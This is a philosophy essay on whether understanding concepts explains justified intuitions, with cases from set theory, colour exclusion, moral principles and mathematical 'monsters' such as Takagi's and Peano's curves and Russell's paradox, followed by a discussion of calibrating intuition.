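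It is also unclear how much a richer concept would contain. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. ZF doesn't settle it even with choice added, and few people have any intuition about it. Levy thinks that from the intuition of an arbitrary function we can be sure the hypothesis is either true or false, but can't tell which. Anyone who thinks Albert's understanding goes far enough beyond the axioms to include choice should be able to explain why it doesn't also settle the continuum hypothesis.

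### One ball into two

Perhaps Albert's intuition doesn't justify him in believing the axiom at all. The best reason to think so is a theorem that Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved in 1924 using the axiom of choice. It implies that a solid ball can be divided into five pieces that can be reassembled, just by moving and turning them, into two solid balls, each the same size as the first.

Their proof uses two rotations of the ball. Two points belong to the same family if some sequence of these rotations, forwards or backwards, carries one to the other. There are infinitely many families and no rule for choosing a point from each, so the proof relies on the axiom to provide a set that contains one point from every family. Rotated copies of this set make up the pieces.

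The result seems absurd because moving and turning things doesn't change their volume. But these pieces, which nobody could cut from a real ball, are so scattered that they have no volume, not even zero, so there is no total that has to stay the same.

Chudnoff thinks the theorem is at most a defeater. If Albert learned of it, he might lose his justification for believing the axiom, at least until he accepted the theorem and saw how much of standard mathematics depends on choice, but that doesn't mean he had no justification before. Chudnoff says the same about constructivism, the view that a mathematical object exists only if someone could construct it. A constructivist has a reason to reject sets that no rule produces, but Albert isn't a constructivist.

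Levy denies that the theorem is evidence against choice, because the objection rests on geometric intuition, which mathematicians have learned to distrust. He cites an argument that some theorems provable without choice also conflict with geometric intuition. But many people find it at least as obvious that one ball cannot become two as that the axiom of choice is true. If the axiom is true, they are wrong about the ball. A supporter of choice may say that these people are misled by their experience of solid objects, whose parts all have volume. An opponent can reply that Albert's experience of choosing from finite collections misleads him in the same way.

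### Red and green

Most people see at once that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, and they don't seem to be relying on a survey of coloured surfaces. Boghossian argues that this knowledge can't come from their concepts either. The exclusion can't be part of the concept *red*, since a person could have that concept without having the concept *green*, and for the same reason it can't be part of *green*. Having both concepts doesn't help, because that is just having the one and having the other. He concludes that seeing that the colours exclude each other takes some further insight.

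This argument needs another assumption. A person could have the concept *square* without the concept *triangle*, or the other way round. But squares have four sides and triangles have three, so someone with both concepts can work out that no square is a triangle. Two concepts can together imply something that neither implies alone. So Boghossian must also assume that *red* and *green* contain nothing similar that we could reason from. This is plausible, because people learn these concepts from samples, not definitions.

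A supporter of the understanding-based view could suggest that everyone who has the concept *red* tacitly follows a general rule that a surface with one colour all over has no other colour all over. People could follow this rule before they had heard of green. But a surface can be both scarlet and red all over, so the rule can't apply to every pair of colour concepts. To use it, a person has to know that being green rules out being red and that being scarlet doesn't, which is very close to what the rule was supposed to explain.

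The supporter can restate the rule in terms of exact shades by saying that no point on a surface has two shades at once and that no shade is both red and green. These claims imply that nothing is red and green all over, but it is unclear whether they are part of our colour concepts. A child who reliably picks out red things seems to have the concept *red* even if she has no view about how many shades a point can have.

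People might also try to imagine a surface that is red and green all over, and fail. Chudnoff allows an understanding-based process to use mental images, so this attempt could count as understanding-based if the images came only from the concepts. But failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it is impossible. Nobody can picture a curve that is jagged at every point, yet such curves exist.

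### Is that the correct concept of wrong?

David Hume claimed that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Boghossian doesn't go quite so far, but he thinks that, whatever is wrong with such a person, they need not misunderstand what they prefer or the concepts *world* and *finger*.

Boghossian's argument is about substantive moral principles, which classify acts described in non-moral terms as right or wrong. "Murder is wrong" may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if "murder" means wrongful killing, the sentence means only that wrongful killing is wrong. Boghossian's example of a substantive principle is that inflicting severe pain on babies just for fun is morally wrong. Most of us are as sure of this as of anything, and he thinks we are justified a priori in believing it.

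On his account, to judge that an act is wrong is to express moral disapproval of it and to claim that it merits this disapproval. This minimal core of the concept doesn't specify which acts merit disapproval, so nobody could derive the principle about babies from it.

Suppose someone's concept of wrong contains more than the core. It might include, for example, that it is wrong to ignore another person's pain when one could relieve it with little sacrifice. This person can deduce a substantive principle from their concept. But Boghossian points out that we can accept the deduction and still ask whether theirs is the correct concept of wrong, the one that picks out the acts that really merit disapproval.

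For example, a society's concept of wrong might include the rule that it is wrong to leave an insult unavenged. Its members can deduce from this concept that a man who ignores an insult has done wrong. A visitor may understand the concept as well as they do and still doubt that the man deserves any disapproval. The members' understanding of the concept doesn't resolve this doubt, just as learning the word "glim" doesn't justify anyone in believing that Mondays bring good luck.

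There is no similar question about quadrilaterals. If someone's concept of a quadrilateral includes having four sides, it makes no sense to ask whether that concept is correct. We can ask only whether other people use the word for the same concept. One might object that biologists argue about the correct concept of a species. Boghossian replies that they are arguing about whether a concept groups things in a way that suits scientific laws, not about whether the claims built into it are true.

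G. E. Moore's open question argument, from 1903, is similar to Boghossian's question but not the same. Moore argued that definitions such as "good means pleasant" fail because people can agree that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. He takes the concept *good* for granted and asks whether it applies to pleasant things, while Boghossian grants that the concept applies and asks whether it is the right one to use.

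Boghossian thinks he needs the new question because Moore's argument has two gaps. As he reads it, the argument assumes that someone could fully understand any substantive moral principle and still reject it. He doesn't accept this about claims in general, and Moore gives no reason to think that moral claims are special. The argument also counts only against the constitutive account, not the basis account. However, his later paper *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori* (2021) says that a modified version of Moore's argument does refute the constitutive account of moral principles, and that only the basis account requires a different argument.

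Boghossian thinks his conclusion applies beyond morality to every normative concept, including *rational* and *justified*. Since knowledge seems to involve justification, he suspects that understanding may not explain the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's story. If so, the understanding-based view would lose its best-known example.

The argument seems to assume that there is a fact, independent of anyone's concept, about which acts merit disapproval. People who think morality is only a matter of the concepts we happen to have would see no further question to ask. Boghossian isn't sure how much of this realism he is presupposing, but says it is no more than he believes.

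### Moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) offer the most direct opposition in *The moral fixed points*. They argue that some substantive moral propositions are conceptual truths, for instance that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. They hold that these "moral fixed points" belong in any system of moral norms for beings like us in worlds similar to ours.

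Kyriacou's *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* explains that, on the theory behind this, concepts have essences. On this theory, a fixed point is true because the essence of *wrong* guarantees that *wrong* applies to whatever falls under a concept such as *torturing kids for fun*. The principle would then hold because of the concepts in it, even though it isn't a disguised definition like "wrongful killing is wrong".

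This suggests an answer to Boghossian. He assumes that people could have a concept of moral wrong that leaves torture out, and that we would then have to ask which concept was correct. If the fixed points are part of what makes a concept moral, no such concept exists. Someone who called things "wrong" but saw nothing wrong with torturing people for a minor inconvenience would be talking about something else, such as etiquette. Boghossian says much the same about a person who sees no plausibility at all in inferring A from "A and B".

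Some philosophers deny even the fixed points. Moral error theorists think that nothing is really right or wrong, so all claims that something is are mistaken. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view falsely implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, also doubts that any substantive moral proposition is a conceptual truth. A defender could borrow Boghossian's reply about Vanna, the logician who rejects an inference because of her theory. Error theorists may still find the claim that torture is wrong compelling when they consider it by itself, and reject it only because of their theory about moral facts.

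Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, defends a more flexible definition. He defines a morally good action as one that is overall important to do because of a universalisable principle, which must belong to a system that includes almost all of certain moral fixed points. Because the system doesn't have to include all of them, a competent person can reject one or two. But this also means that the definition doesn't guarantee any particular fixed point, so understanding "morally good" wouldn't be enough to justify believing it. Wikforss's view of *vixen* has the same drawback.

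At most, fixed points would explain the most extreme cases. Many people also have the intuition that it is wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Someone who disagrees is plainly still talking about morality, so the concept *wrong* doesn't settle whether pushing him is wrong.

### What understanding leaves out

The four counterexamples put the gap between understanding and intuition in different places.

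| Case | What the concepts may contain | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan curve theorem | definitions that imply the theorem | a quick and reliable route from the definitions to the intuition |
| Axiom of choice | the ZF axioms | a premise from which the axiom follows |
| Red and green | how each colour looks | a reason why the two exclude each other |
| Moral principles | perhaps the principle itself | a reason to think the concept is correct |

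Supporters of the understanding-based view therefore need a different answer for each case. A discovery in psychology could answer the case of the theorem. For the axiom of choice and the colours, they need to show that ordinary concepts contain more than they seem to, which is fairly promising for the axiom of choice because of the idea of an arbitrary collection. Adding content doesn't help with moral principles, because we can also ask whether the enriched concept is correct. Supporters could rule out that question only by claiming that every moral concept must include the principle, which is plausible for very few principles.

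But a counterexample also needs an intuition that justifies a belief. The colour case is the strongest here, since hardly anyone doubts that red and green exclude each other. Moral principles are more open to challenge, because an error theorist will say that moral intuitions justify nothing.

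## If understanding is not the source, what makes an intuition trustworthy?

If some justified intuitions go beyond the concepts in them, something other than understanding has to explain why they justify beliefs. The main rival to the understanding-based view compares intuition with perception. Someone who sees an apple on a table has reason to believe an apple is there because that is how things look, not because of what they understand about apples. Chudnoff, Bengson and Boghossian all think intuitions justify beliefs in a similar way, but disagree about which feature of an intuition enables it to do so.

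### Seeming to see what makes it true

Chudnoff compares two views of a dog, one with a bar hiding the dog's middle and one with nothing in the way. Both make it look as if the dog has a middle, but only the unobstructed view makes it seem to the viewer that they are seeing the middle itself. Chudnoff says an experience has presentational phenomenology for a proposition when it makes the proposition seem true and also makes it seem to the person that they are aware of whatever makes it true.

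Chudnoff thinks that many intuitions are like the unobstructed view. For example, people can "see" that if a is less than 1, then 2 − 2a is greater than 0, because they can see how a's being less than 1 makes 2a less than 2, so that subtracting it from 2 leaves something over. By contrast, someone might calculate that √7 + √10 is greater than √3 + √17 without seeing how it is so. This inequality is false as published, since the left side is about 5.81 and the right side about 5.86. The error supports his contrast, because hardly anyone would notice it just by looking.

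Bengson's review of Chudnoff's book *Intuition* (2013) explains how the book's account applies to the proposition that two circles can have at most two points in common. People who find this obvious seem to be aware of circularity, an abstract property, and the proposition seems true to them because of this awareness. Chudnoff holds that such an experience gives them some justification by itself, though a defeater can remove it. To know that the proposition is true, they must actually be aware of what makes it true, not just seem to be.

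This account doesn't restrict how the mind produces an intuition. Albert's intuition about the Jordan curve theorem could therefore justify his belief even if no reliable process limited to his concepts could have produced it. But it is unclear whether the intuition meets Chudnoff's standard for every curve. Albert can seem to see how a smooth curve separates the inside from the outside, but he can't picture jagged curves, so his intuition about them may be more like seeing the dog with a bar across its middle.

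### Bengson's simpler version

Bengson thinks an intuition is trustworthy as long as it presents a proposition as true. He explains this by comparing it with other mental states. A woman who hopes a shop is open does not thereby take it to be open. If she believes it is open, she does take it to be open, but she may do so only because a friend told her. If she is standing in front of the shop and sees that it is open, her experience presents it to her as open.

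The same differences occur in mathematics. Someone may have memorised that the square root of 2,209 is 47, and believe it, although it doesn't strike her as true. Bengson contrasts this with the mathematician Ramanujan, who saw at once that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Most other people who know this believe it without it striking them as true.

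Bengson's main claim is that if an experience presents something to a person as true, and she has no reason to question the experience, she has at least some justification for believing it. Suppose it looks to a woman as if there is an apple on the table, and she has no reason to distrust her eyes. It would be unfair to criticise her for believing there is one, and she would be reasoning badly if she concluded there wasn't. Bengson thinks the same is true of someone with an intuition. He doesn't think the justification comes from sensations, because people can usually tell where their thumb is when their hand is behind their back, and they are justified in believing it even if they feel very little.

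On this view, giving correct answers is not enough. Bengson imagines someone who is asked whether identity is transitive, that is, whether a must be c if a is b and b is c. She answers correctly, but neither "yes" nor "no" strikes her as true. She resembles people with blindsight, who can correctly answer questions about objects they have no visual experience of. However reliable she is, she lacks the justification that an intuition would give her.

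Bengson objects that Chudnoff's extra requirement excludes many ordinary intuitions. For example, it may strike someone that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, even though she has no sense of what makes this true. Chudnoff accepts that many intuitions about whether a particular act is right or wrong don't meet the requirement.

Bengson also doubts that seeming to be aware of abstract things helps justify an intuition. Suppose two pupils each picture two triangles that match in two sides and the angle between them. Ada just sees that the triangles must be the same shape and size. Ben can't tell, but he imagines that they are because his tutor has asked him to consider various possibilities. Both pupils have the same lines and angles in mind, but only Ada has any reason to believe that the triangles are the same shape and size. Chudnoff can reply that his account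 also requires the claim to seem true, and it doesn't seem true to Ben. The example shows that awareness of the lines isn't enough to justify the belief, but it leaves open whether that awareness contributes.

Bengson gives two reasons to think that understanding doesn't justify intuitive beliefs either. A person can understand the claim that nothing is both so and not so just as well as she understands its negation, but she is justified in believing only the one she intuits. And Frege thought that the mathematician Karl Weierstrass badly misunderstood what numbers are, yet credited him with many true thoughts about them based on "sound intuition". Neither example is decisive. A supporter of the understanding-based view can say that understanding a contradiction lets us see that it is false, and that Weierstrass understood numbers well enough to see the truths he saw.

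### Impressions of obvious truth

Philosophers treat the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge as strong enough to overturn a whole theory, so a slight impression that it is true would not be enough. Boghossian points out that a proposition can seem obviously true, not merely true. He says that someone who finds a proposition obvious thinks any competent, rational person would accept it without evidence, so it should take a great deal to make them give it up. He compares this difference in strength to differences between the senses. Sight gives people strong reason to believe there are tomatoes in front of them, touch somewhat less, smell perhaps less still, and hearing very little.

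Boghossian argues that the basis account can't do without such impressions, because nobody works out the verdict on Smith from a definition of knowledge. Readers may suggest that Smith lacks knowledge because he reasoned from a false belief about who would get the job, or because he could easily have been wrong. But the verdict would stand even if every such explanation failed. Boghossian therefore thinks that understanding can justify the verdict only by making it seem true.

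A critic might say instead that readers unconsciously hold a theory of knowledge that implies the verdict. Boghossian asks why we should trust this theory over the explicit one it contradicts. People seem naturally to believe that a bomb dropped from a moving plane falls straight down. According to physics, it keeps moving forwards as it falls, and nobody gives up physics because of that belief.

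He admits he has not yet shown that seemings avoid the same difficulty. It may well seem obvious to people that the bomb will fall straight down, and they are right to give up this belief. But they can test that belief by dropping something from a moving vehicle, and they have no similar way to test the verdict on Smith.

### Does anyone have these experiences?

Ernest Sosa, like Williamson, finds no intellectual seeming in himself. Williamson notices only an inclination to believe, and Sosa notices only the thought of the proposition and an attraction to it. Chudnoff suggests they are looking for the wrong thing. He thinks an intuition consists of thoughts and mental images, much as a statue consists of clay, so someone who looks for an experience separate from them will not find one. Bengson replies that the thoughts and images might only accompany the intuition.

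Boghossian's simpler answer is that most of the dozens of judgements someone makes when looking around a room have no distinctive feel, yet nobody concludes that there are no judgements. He also gives examples in which how something seems changes while sensation stays the same. "The horse raced past the barn fell" seems ungrammatical to most people at first, but it seems fine once they take it to be about a horse that someone raced past the barn, even though the words look the same.

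Koksvik (2011), in *Intuition, Belief and Rational Criticisability*, argues without relying on introspection that if intuitions were beliefs, people would be open to rational criticism in cases where we know they are not. For example, the false principle about sets still strikes Bealer as true. If this intuition were a belief, he would believe both the principle and its negation, which would be irrational, but he is not being irrational. This is a good argument against identifying intuitions with beliefs, but a weaker one against Williamson, since feeling inclined to believe something one rejects need not be irrational either.

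The case for seemings therefore depends mostly on what they are supposed to explain. Boghossian thinks a mere inclination couldn't justify the verdict on Smith, but he concedes that it could if reliability were what justified beliefs. So reliabilists can accept Williamson's report and still think the verdict is justified.

### Prejudices that seem obvious

Someone raised in a strict caste society may find it obvious that the lowest caste should not use the same well as everyone else. Ichikawa and Jarvis, in *Hybrid Virtue Epistemology and the A Priori*, discuss Ernest Sosa's objection that an intuition may come from bias or superstition, in which case it justifies nothing. Bengson can reply that feeling drawn to a claim for such reasons is not always an intuition. In his example, a scientist feels drawn to his refuted theory because he is fond of it, not because it strikes him as true. But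 the rule about the well may really strike someone as true, and then this reply does not apply.

In that case, Bengson has to say that the intuition gives the person some justification until they have reason to question it. This is less strange than it sounds, because many philosophers think that if a computer secretly fed a woman's brain the experience of sitting in a garden, she would be justified in believing that she was in one. And someone with a prejudice can gain a reason to question it, for example by learning how the custom began.

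The objection is more serious for Boghossian, since he thinks impressions of obvious truth give strong justification. However, his account of obviousness also suggests how people can lose that justification. Someone who finds a claim obvious and then meets competent people who reject it has evidence that not every competent person would accept it. This would help undermine the prejudice about the well. But it would also threaten philosophical claims that experts dispute, such as the claim that whoever knows something believes it. Boghossian can say that these experts' theories have misled them, but a defender of the caste system can say the same about outsiders.

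Ichikawa and Jarvis raise the opposite problem. Suppose a woman considers the claim that if it isn't raining, then nobody knows that it is raining, but the claim doesn't strike her as true. They think that if she doesn't believe it, she is less rational than she could be. If so, she has justification for believing it even without an intuition. On their view, such justification often comes from the proposition itself rather than from anyone's psychological state. This is compatible with Bengson's claim that intuitions justify beliefs, but it would make intuitions less important.

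### How could a mind keep track of abstract facts?

If some intuitions don't come from our concepts, we again have to explain how we could know about abstract things. Numbers and sets don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how anyone's beliefs about them could be reliable. Benacerraf raised this problem, called the access problem, about mathematical knowledge, and the philosopher Hartry Field restated it as a question about reliability.

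Bengson points out that the problem arises for anyone who believes in abstract objects, whether or not they believe in intuition. Someone who accepts his view of intuition could deny that there are such objects, reject the demand for a connection with them, or admit that nobody has found one yet. They could also adopt Mark Balaguer's view that every mathematical object that could exist does, so any consistent mathematical theory is true of some of them. This would explain why mathematicians get things right, but only by making it very easy to be right, and it would not help with the verdict on Smith.

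Chudnoff tries to explain how an intuition could make someone aware of an abstract object without being caused by it. He thinks an experience makes someone aware of an object if the experience depends on the object in the right way and makes the object stand out from its background. A dog causes the experience of seeing it, whereas an intuition depends on an abstract object because the object is part of what makes the intuition the experience it is. In *Chudnoff on the Awareness of Abstract Objects*, Witmer compares this to a statue of Plato. It may be essential to the statue that its parts form a figure resembling Plato, and it may likewise be essential to an intuition about addition that its thoughts and images fit together in a way that picks out addition.

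Witmer tests this account with the story of Amy, who lives in a world where objects never cause people's visual experiences. She hallucinates a brown dog in front of her, and by luck there is one, but she doesn't know it's there. Witmer then adds what Chudnoff requires. This particular hallucination could not have occurred unless the dog had been there, and by its nature it distinguishes a brown dog from, say, a black cat. The dog still plays no part in causing it. Witmer thinks Amy still doesn't know the dog is there, and he sees no relevant difference between her and someone who has an intuition about circles.

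He adds that Amy could have had a hallucination that felt the same, had the same causes, and occurred with the same dog in front of her, but was not by its nature tied to the dog. It is hard to believe that such a tie could turn a lucky hallucination into awareness of a dog.

Chudnoff replies that Witmer may have described only a combination of a hallucination and a dog. The combination couldn't exist without the dog, but that doesn't make it an experience of the dog. Similarly, if Chudnoff draws a dog that happens to look like his own dog, Harry, combining the drawing with Harry doesn't make it a picture of Harry. Chudnoff says that both an intuition's existence and what it is like must depend on the abstract object. But Witmer had tried to include this dependence, and he says he meant to describe an experience, not a combination.

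Chudnoff tentatively compares the relation between an intuition and the particular abstract object it picks out to similarity. We can explain why two things are similar only by describing them. He also refuses to prove that intuitions make us aware of abstract objects without assuming that they can give us knowledge. He aims only to show how such awareness is possible.

Even if Chudnoff succeeds, his account doesn't explain why intuitions should usually be right. The false principle about sets strikes people as true, just as many true principles do. He can say that nobody is aware of a fact in the false case, but his account gives no reason to expect such cases to be rare. Witmer, who agrees that people have intuitive knowledge, is inclined to return to some version of the understanding-based view.

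Boghossian's answer appeals to reliability rather than awareness. He argues that people have concepts such as *follows from* because thinking about what follows from what helps them survive, and it helps more if they usually get it right. If they make these judgements by intuition, evolution would have favoured fairly reliable intuitions. For example, someone who sees two snakes go into a hole and only one come out is safer if she concludes that the other is still inside. The conclusion is useful because the snake is dangerous, so the explanation doesn't require numbers to cause anything.

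Boghossian offers this only as a "proof of concept", to answer the argument that no scientifically respectable explanation is possible. The explanation is plausible for simple logic and arithmetic, but much less so for the axiom of choice or for curves that are jagged everywhere, because nobody's survival has depended on them. In morality, evolution may have favoured loyalty to one's own group whether or not such loyalty is right. Judgements about knowledge are somewhere in between. It helps to be able to tell who knows where the water is, but this doesn't require being right about odd cases like Smith's.

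### Cummins's demand for a test

Even if intuitions could be reliable, we still need to find out whether they are. Philosophers often revise their theories to fit their intuitions and reject some intuitions to fit their theories, until the two agree. They call this reflective equilibrium. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) says the method's authority comes from its similarity to how scientists adjust theories and observations to each other.

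But scientists can test the instruments that produce their observations. Critics asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were only an effect of his telescope. Cummins says the right response was to point the telescope at things of known size and shape. He calls such a test calibration, in the same sense as calibrating a thermometer.

In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe explains that Cummins thinks a test of intuition would need a way of finding the answers that doesn't rely on philosophical intuitions, even those of experts, or on any other source that itself needs testing. The test also could not use only cases that everyone already agreed about.

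Cummins thinks only a fully developed theory could meet these conditions. But a philosopher whose theory settled every question about knowledge would no longer need intuitions about knowledge, so Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". He also thinks intuitions most probably come from unconscious theories that are very likely to be inaccurate.

### Could perception pass the test?

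David Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, doubts that scepticism about intuition is any more reasonable than scepticism about perception, memory or introspection. Irikefe uses a similar comparison against Cummins. An eye specialist tests people's sight with a chart, but relies on her own sight to judge their answers. Another specialist may have tested her eyes, but he relied on his own sight to do it. Eventually someone has to rely on untested eyes, so human sight could never pass Cummins's test.

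Galileo's telescope couldn't pass that test either, since people knew the sizes and shapes of things through senses that also needed testing. Irikefe cites Edouard Machery's point that Galileo tested the telescope on objects such as towers, not on the mountains of the moon, which might have looked different in ways he couldn't anticipate. Opponents such as Martin Horky used this against him.

Brian Weatherson has suggested an important difference between perception and intuition. Sight and touch are separate senses that can check each other. For example, a straight stick half in water looks bent but feels straight. It is hard to see how to divide intuition into kinds that could check each other in this way. Irikefe replies that touch needs testing as much as sight does. By Cummins's standard, using one to test the other is like testing a platinum thermometer with an untested mercury one.

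But two untested thermometers can provide evidence that both work. Suppose each shows a whole number from 1 to 100. If both were broken and showed numbers at random, they would match about once in a hundred readings, and three times in a row about once in a million. Repeated matches are therefore good evidence that both are responding to the temperature, unless something else makes them agree, such as a fault they might share if they came from the same factory. Sight and touch work very differently, so a shared fault is unlikely to explain why people can nearly always touch apples where they see them.

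Irikefe is right that Cummins asks too much, since no source could pass his test before anyone relied on it. But there is better evidence for trusting perception than for trusting intuitions about cases like Smith's. Philosophers who agree about Smith may share the same errors, because they have read many of the same books and often teach one another. They can check that the verdict fits with their other verdicts about knowledge, but those are intuitions too.

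Bengson can reply that people don't have to test their intuitions before trusting them, just as children can learn by looking before they know whether their eyes are reliable. But he accepts that a sceptical challenge can give people a reason to question their intuitions, and that everyone could have such a reason even if his view is right. His view may explain why it is reasonable to start from intuitions, but people can't use it to work out which intuitions are true.

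Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues consider a less demanding test in *Intuition & Calibration* (2012). Philosophers would check intuitions in cases where they can find the answer another way, then extend the results to similar cases where they can't, as Galileo did with his telescope when he turned from towers to the moon. Weinberg and colleagues think philosophers have no good way to do this yet but may find one. Irikefe thinks philosophers can already do it. But it is hard to decide whether everyday cases of knowledge are similar enough to Smith's.

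Mathematicians are in a better position because they can often calculate an answer or look for a proof. These checks still rely partly on intuition, since a person following a proof has to see that each step is correct. But the steps are usually much simpler than the theorem, and a computer can check them too. Proofs have confirmed some claims that already seemed obvious, such as the Jordan curve theorem, and refuted others, such as the principle about sets.

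## How often has mathematical intuition been wrong?

Mathematicians once found three false claims obvious: that a continuous curve has a tangent at most of its points, that a curve cannot fill a square, and that every condition determines a set. The arguments against these claims are short, and the mistakes have different causes.

### A curve with no definite slope

A tangent is a straight line that touches a curve at a point and runs in the same direction as the curve there. A square has no tangent at its corners, so mathematicians knew that a curve could lack tangents at some points, but they expected such points to be rare. In *The crisis in intuition*, a series of lectures given in Vienna in the 1920s, Hans Hahn describes how Karl Weierstrass discovered curves with no tangent at any point. Hahn also gives a simpler example, which the Japanese mathematician Teiji Takagi built by adding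 up zigzags.

The first zigzag is a single tooth. It rises in a straight line from height 0 at x = 0 to height 1/2 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The second has two teeth, each half as wide and half as tall. The third has four teeth, with width and height halved again, and so on forever. The height of Takagi's curve at each point is the sum of the heights of all the zigzags there.

The curve has no jumps. The zigzags have heights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so all those after the tenth together add at most 1/1,024. The sum of the first ten is an unbroken line, and the finished curve stays within 1/1,024 of it. Sums of more zigzags are also unbroken and come as close to the finished curve as we like, so it can't have a jump of any size.

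Halving both the width and the height of a tooth doesn't change how steep it is, so every zigzag rises with slope 1 or falls with slope −1. To look for the slope of the whole curve at x = 1/3, we can measure its average slope over an interval around that point, then keep halving the interval. Each time we halve it, one more zigzag contributes to the average slope, adding or subtracting 1. Smaller zigzags don't contribute, because their height is 0 at both ends of the interval.

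| Interval containing 1/3 | Slopes of the zigzags | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 1 − 1 + 1 | 1 |
| 5/16 to 3/8 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 | 0 |

If the curve had a slope at 1/3, these averages would approach it. Instead they alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The pattern is different at other points, but each halving changes the average by exactly 1, so the averages never settle on a number. At some points they grow without limit, and one could say the curve is vertical there, but these points are so sparse that their total length is zero.

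Hahn says that intuition can hardly follow the figure after a few steps and fails completely for the finished curve. But people can follow the argument about slopes, and they accept each step because it seems obvious.

### A curve that fills a square

In 1890 Giuseppe Peano proved that a moving point can pass through every point of a square in a finite time without jumping. David Hilbert soon found a version that is easier to describe. His version divides the square into four smaller squares, and the point spends a quarter of a minute in each. It then divides each of these squares into four, and the point spends a sixteenth of a minute in each of the sixteen, always moving on to a square that shares a side with the last one. The division continues in this way forever.

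At any instant, the point is inside a series of squares that shrink to a single location, so its position is fixed. It never jumps, because in a very short time it can only reach a tiny square next to the one it was in. It also reaches every location in the large square. Each location lies inside its own series of shrinking squares, and the point visits these during shorter and shorter periods, so there is an instant when it is exactly at that location.

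The original intuition is partly right, because a continuous path that fills a square must visit some points more than once. But some simple closed curves, which never cross themselves, still have positive area.

A defender of intuition can blame the definition of a curve for both Takagi's and Peano's examples. Mathematicians had defined a curve as the path of a point that moves without jumping, which covers far more than anyone had pictured. Hahn himself says that nobody would consider a whole square simply a curve. As with Albert, people's own concept of a curve may have covered only curves that someone could draw. If so, their understanding of that concept did not mislead them.

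### Russell's paradox

The failure of intuition about sets is harder to explain this way. The principle is that for any condition, there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. For example, there is a set of all teacups. This set is not a teacup, so it isn't a member of itself. But the set of all things that are not teacups is not a teacup either, so it is a member of itself.

In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the condition of being a set that is not a member of itself. According to the principle, there is a set R of all such sets. Suppose R is a member of itself. Then it meets the condition, so it is not a member of itself, a contradiction. So R is not a member of itself. But then it meets the condition, so it is a member of itself. Since the principle leads to a contradiction, it is false.

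The same reasoning shows that no man in a village shaves exactly those men in the village who don't shave themselves. Hardly anyone finds this disturbing, because nothing about villages or shaving suggests that such a man must exist. The concept of a set, by contrast, seems to guarantee that R exists.

This is the hardest of the three failures for the understanding-based view, because the principle seems to express what a set is. Russell's counterexample uses only the concepts *set*, *member* and *not*. It doesn't depend on a curve that nobody can picture, or on anything else that someone with an ordinary concept of a set might have overlooked.

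A supporter of the view could say that people who found the principle obvious did not fully understand what a set is. They included Gottlob Frege, who had spent years working on the foundations of arithmetic and whose system of logic included an axiom that leads to Russell's contradiction. If he lacked full understanding, it is hard to know who has it. Alternatively, their concept of a set may have been inconsistent. In that case, they may have understood it fully, and their understanding led them to a falsehood.

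The supporter's best reply is that the reliability condition allows exceptions. A process that draws only on concepts might usually produce truths but go wrong about sets. The supporter then has to describe this process in a way that explains why it works for *vixen* but fails for *set*, without just listing the cases where it gives the right answer.

### Can people trust or retrain their intuitions?

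Hahn's other examples include a map on which three countries meet at every point of every border, like the shores of the Lakes of Wada. He concludes that intuition is "a wholly unreliable guide" even in simple questions of geometry, and that no branch of mathematics should rest on it. Mathematicians had therefore set out to define every concept and prove every theorem using logic alone.

The logician Solomon Feferman defended the everyday use of intuition against examples like these, which mathematicians call monsters. Mathematicians constantly rely on geometrical and physical intuition, both trained and untrained, in their research and teaching. The monsters don't make this unreasonable, because a mathematician who needs a curve to have tangents can assume it is smooth and then picture a smooth curve without worrying about Takagi's.

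Hahn and Feferman are partly talking about different uses of intuition. Hahn is right that a claim about all continuous curves needs a proof, however obvious it seems. But intuition may still be a good guide to which claims are worth trying to prove, or to how a proof might go. The failures Hahn describes in detail are also about what happens after infinitely many steps. Intuition gets ordinary triangles and circles right, so it is strange to call it "wholly unreliable".

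Hahn also says that our intuition of space is only "force of habit rooted in psychological inertia", not independent of experience as Kant thought. People once found it absurd that the earth is a sphere, but no longer do. Hahn expects that if physicists go on using new geometries and children learn them early, those geometries will come to seem as intuitive as ordinary three-dimensional space.

If he is right, mathematicians can retrain their intuitions by working with new examples until they know what to expect of them. Someone who has studied Takagi's curve is less likely to assume that a curve built from pieces with tangents must have tangents itself. Albert, as a student of set theory, learned to picture sets as forming in stages, each set after its members. In this picture no set is a member of itself, so R would have to contain every set. But more sets form after every stage, so R can't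 form at any stage.

Habit alone doesn't make an intuition accurate, since people were used to thinking that the earth is flat. Training helps when proofs or measurements correct the learner's mistakes, but it doesn't always remove the old impression. The false principle about sets, for example, still seems true to Bealer.

Retraining also causes a problem for the understanding-based view. If a trained mathematician's intuition draws on examples she has studied, it relies on more than the concepts in the proposition. Her training may instead have changed her concepts, but then supporters of the view have to explain which of the things she learned became part of those concepts.

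### What experts believed before 2026

Mathematicians also hold strong opinions about unproved claims. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, writes that expressing these opinions reveals "our experience, intuition and biases". Over a few weeks in October and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled many such claims, and some of the mathematicians' opinions turned out to be wrong.

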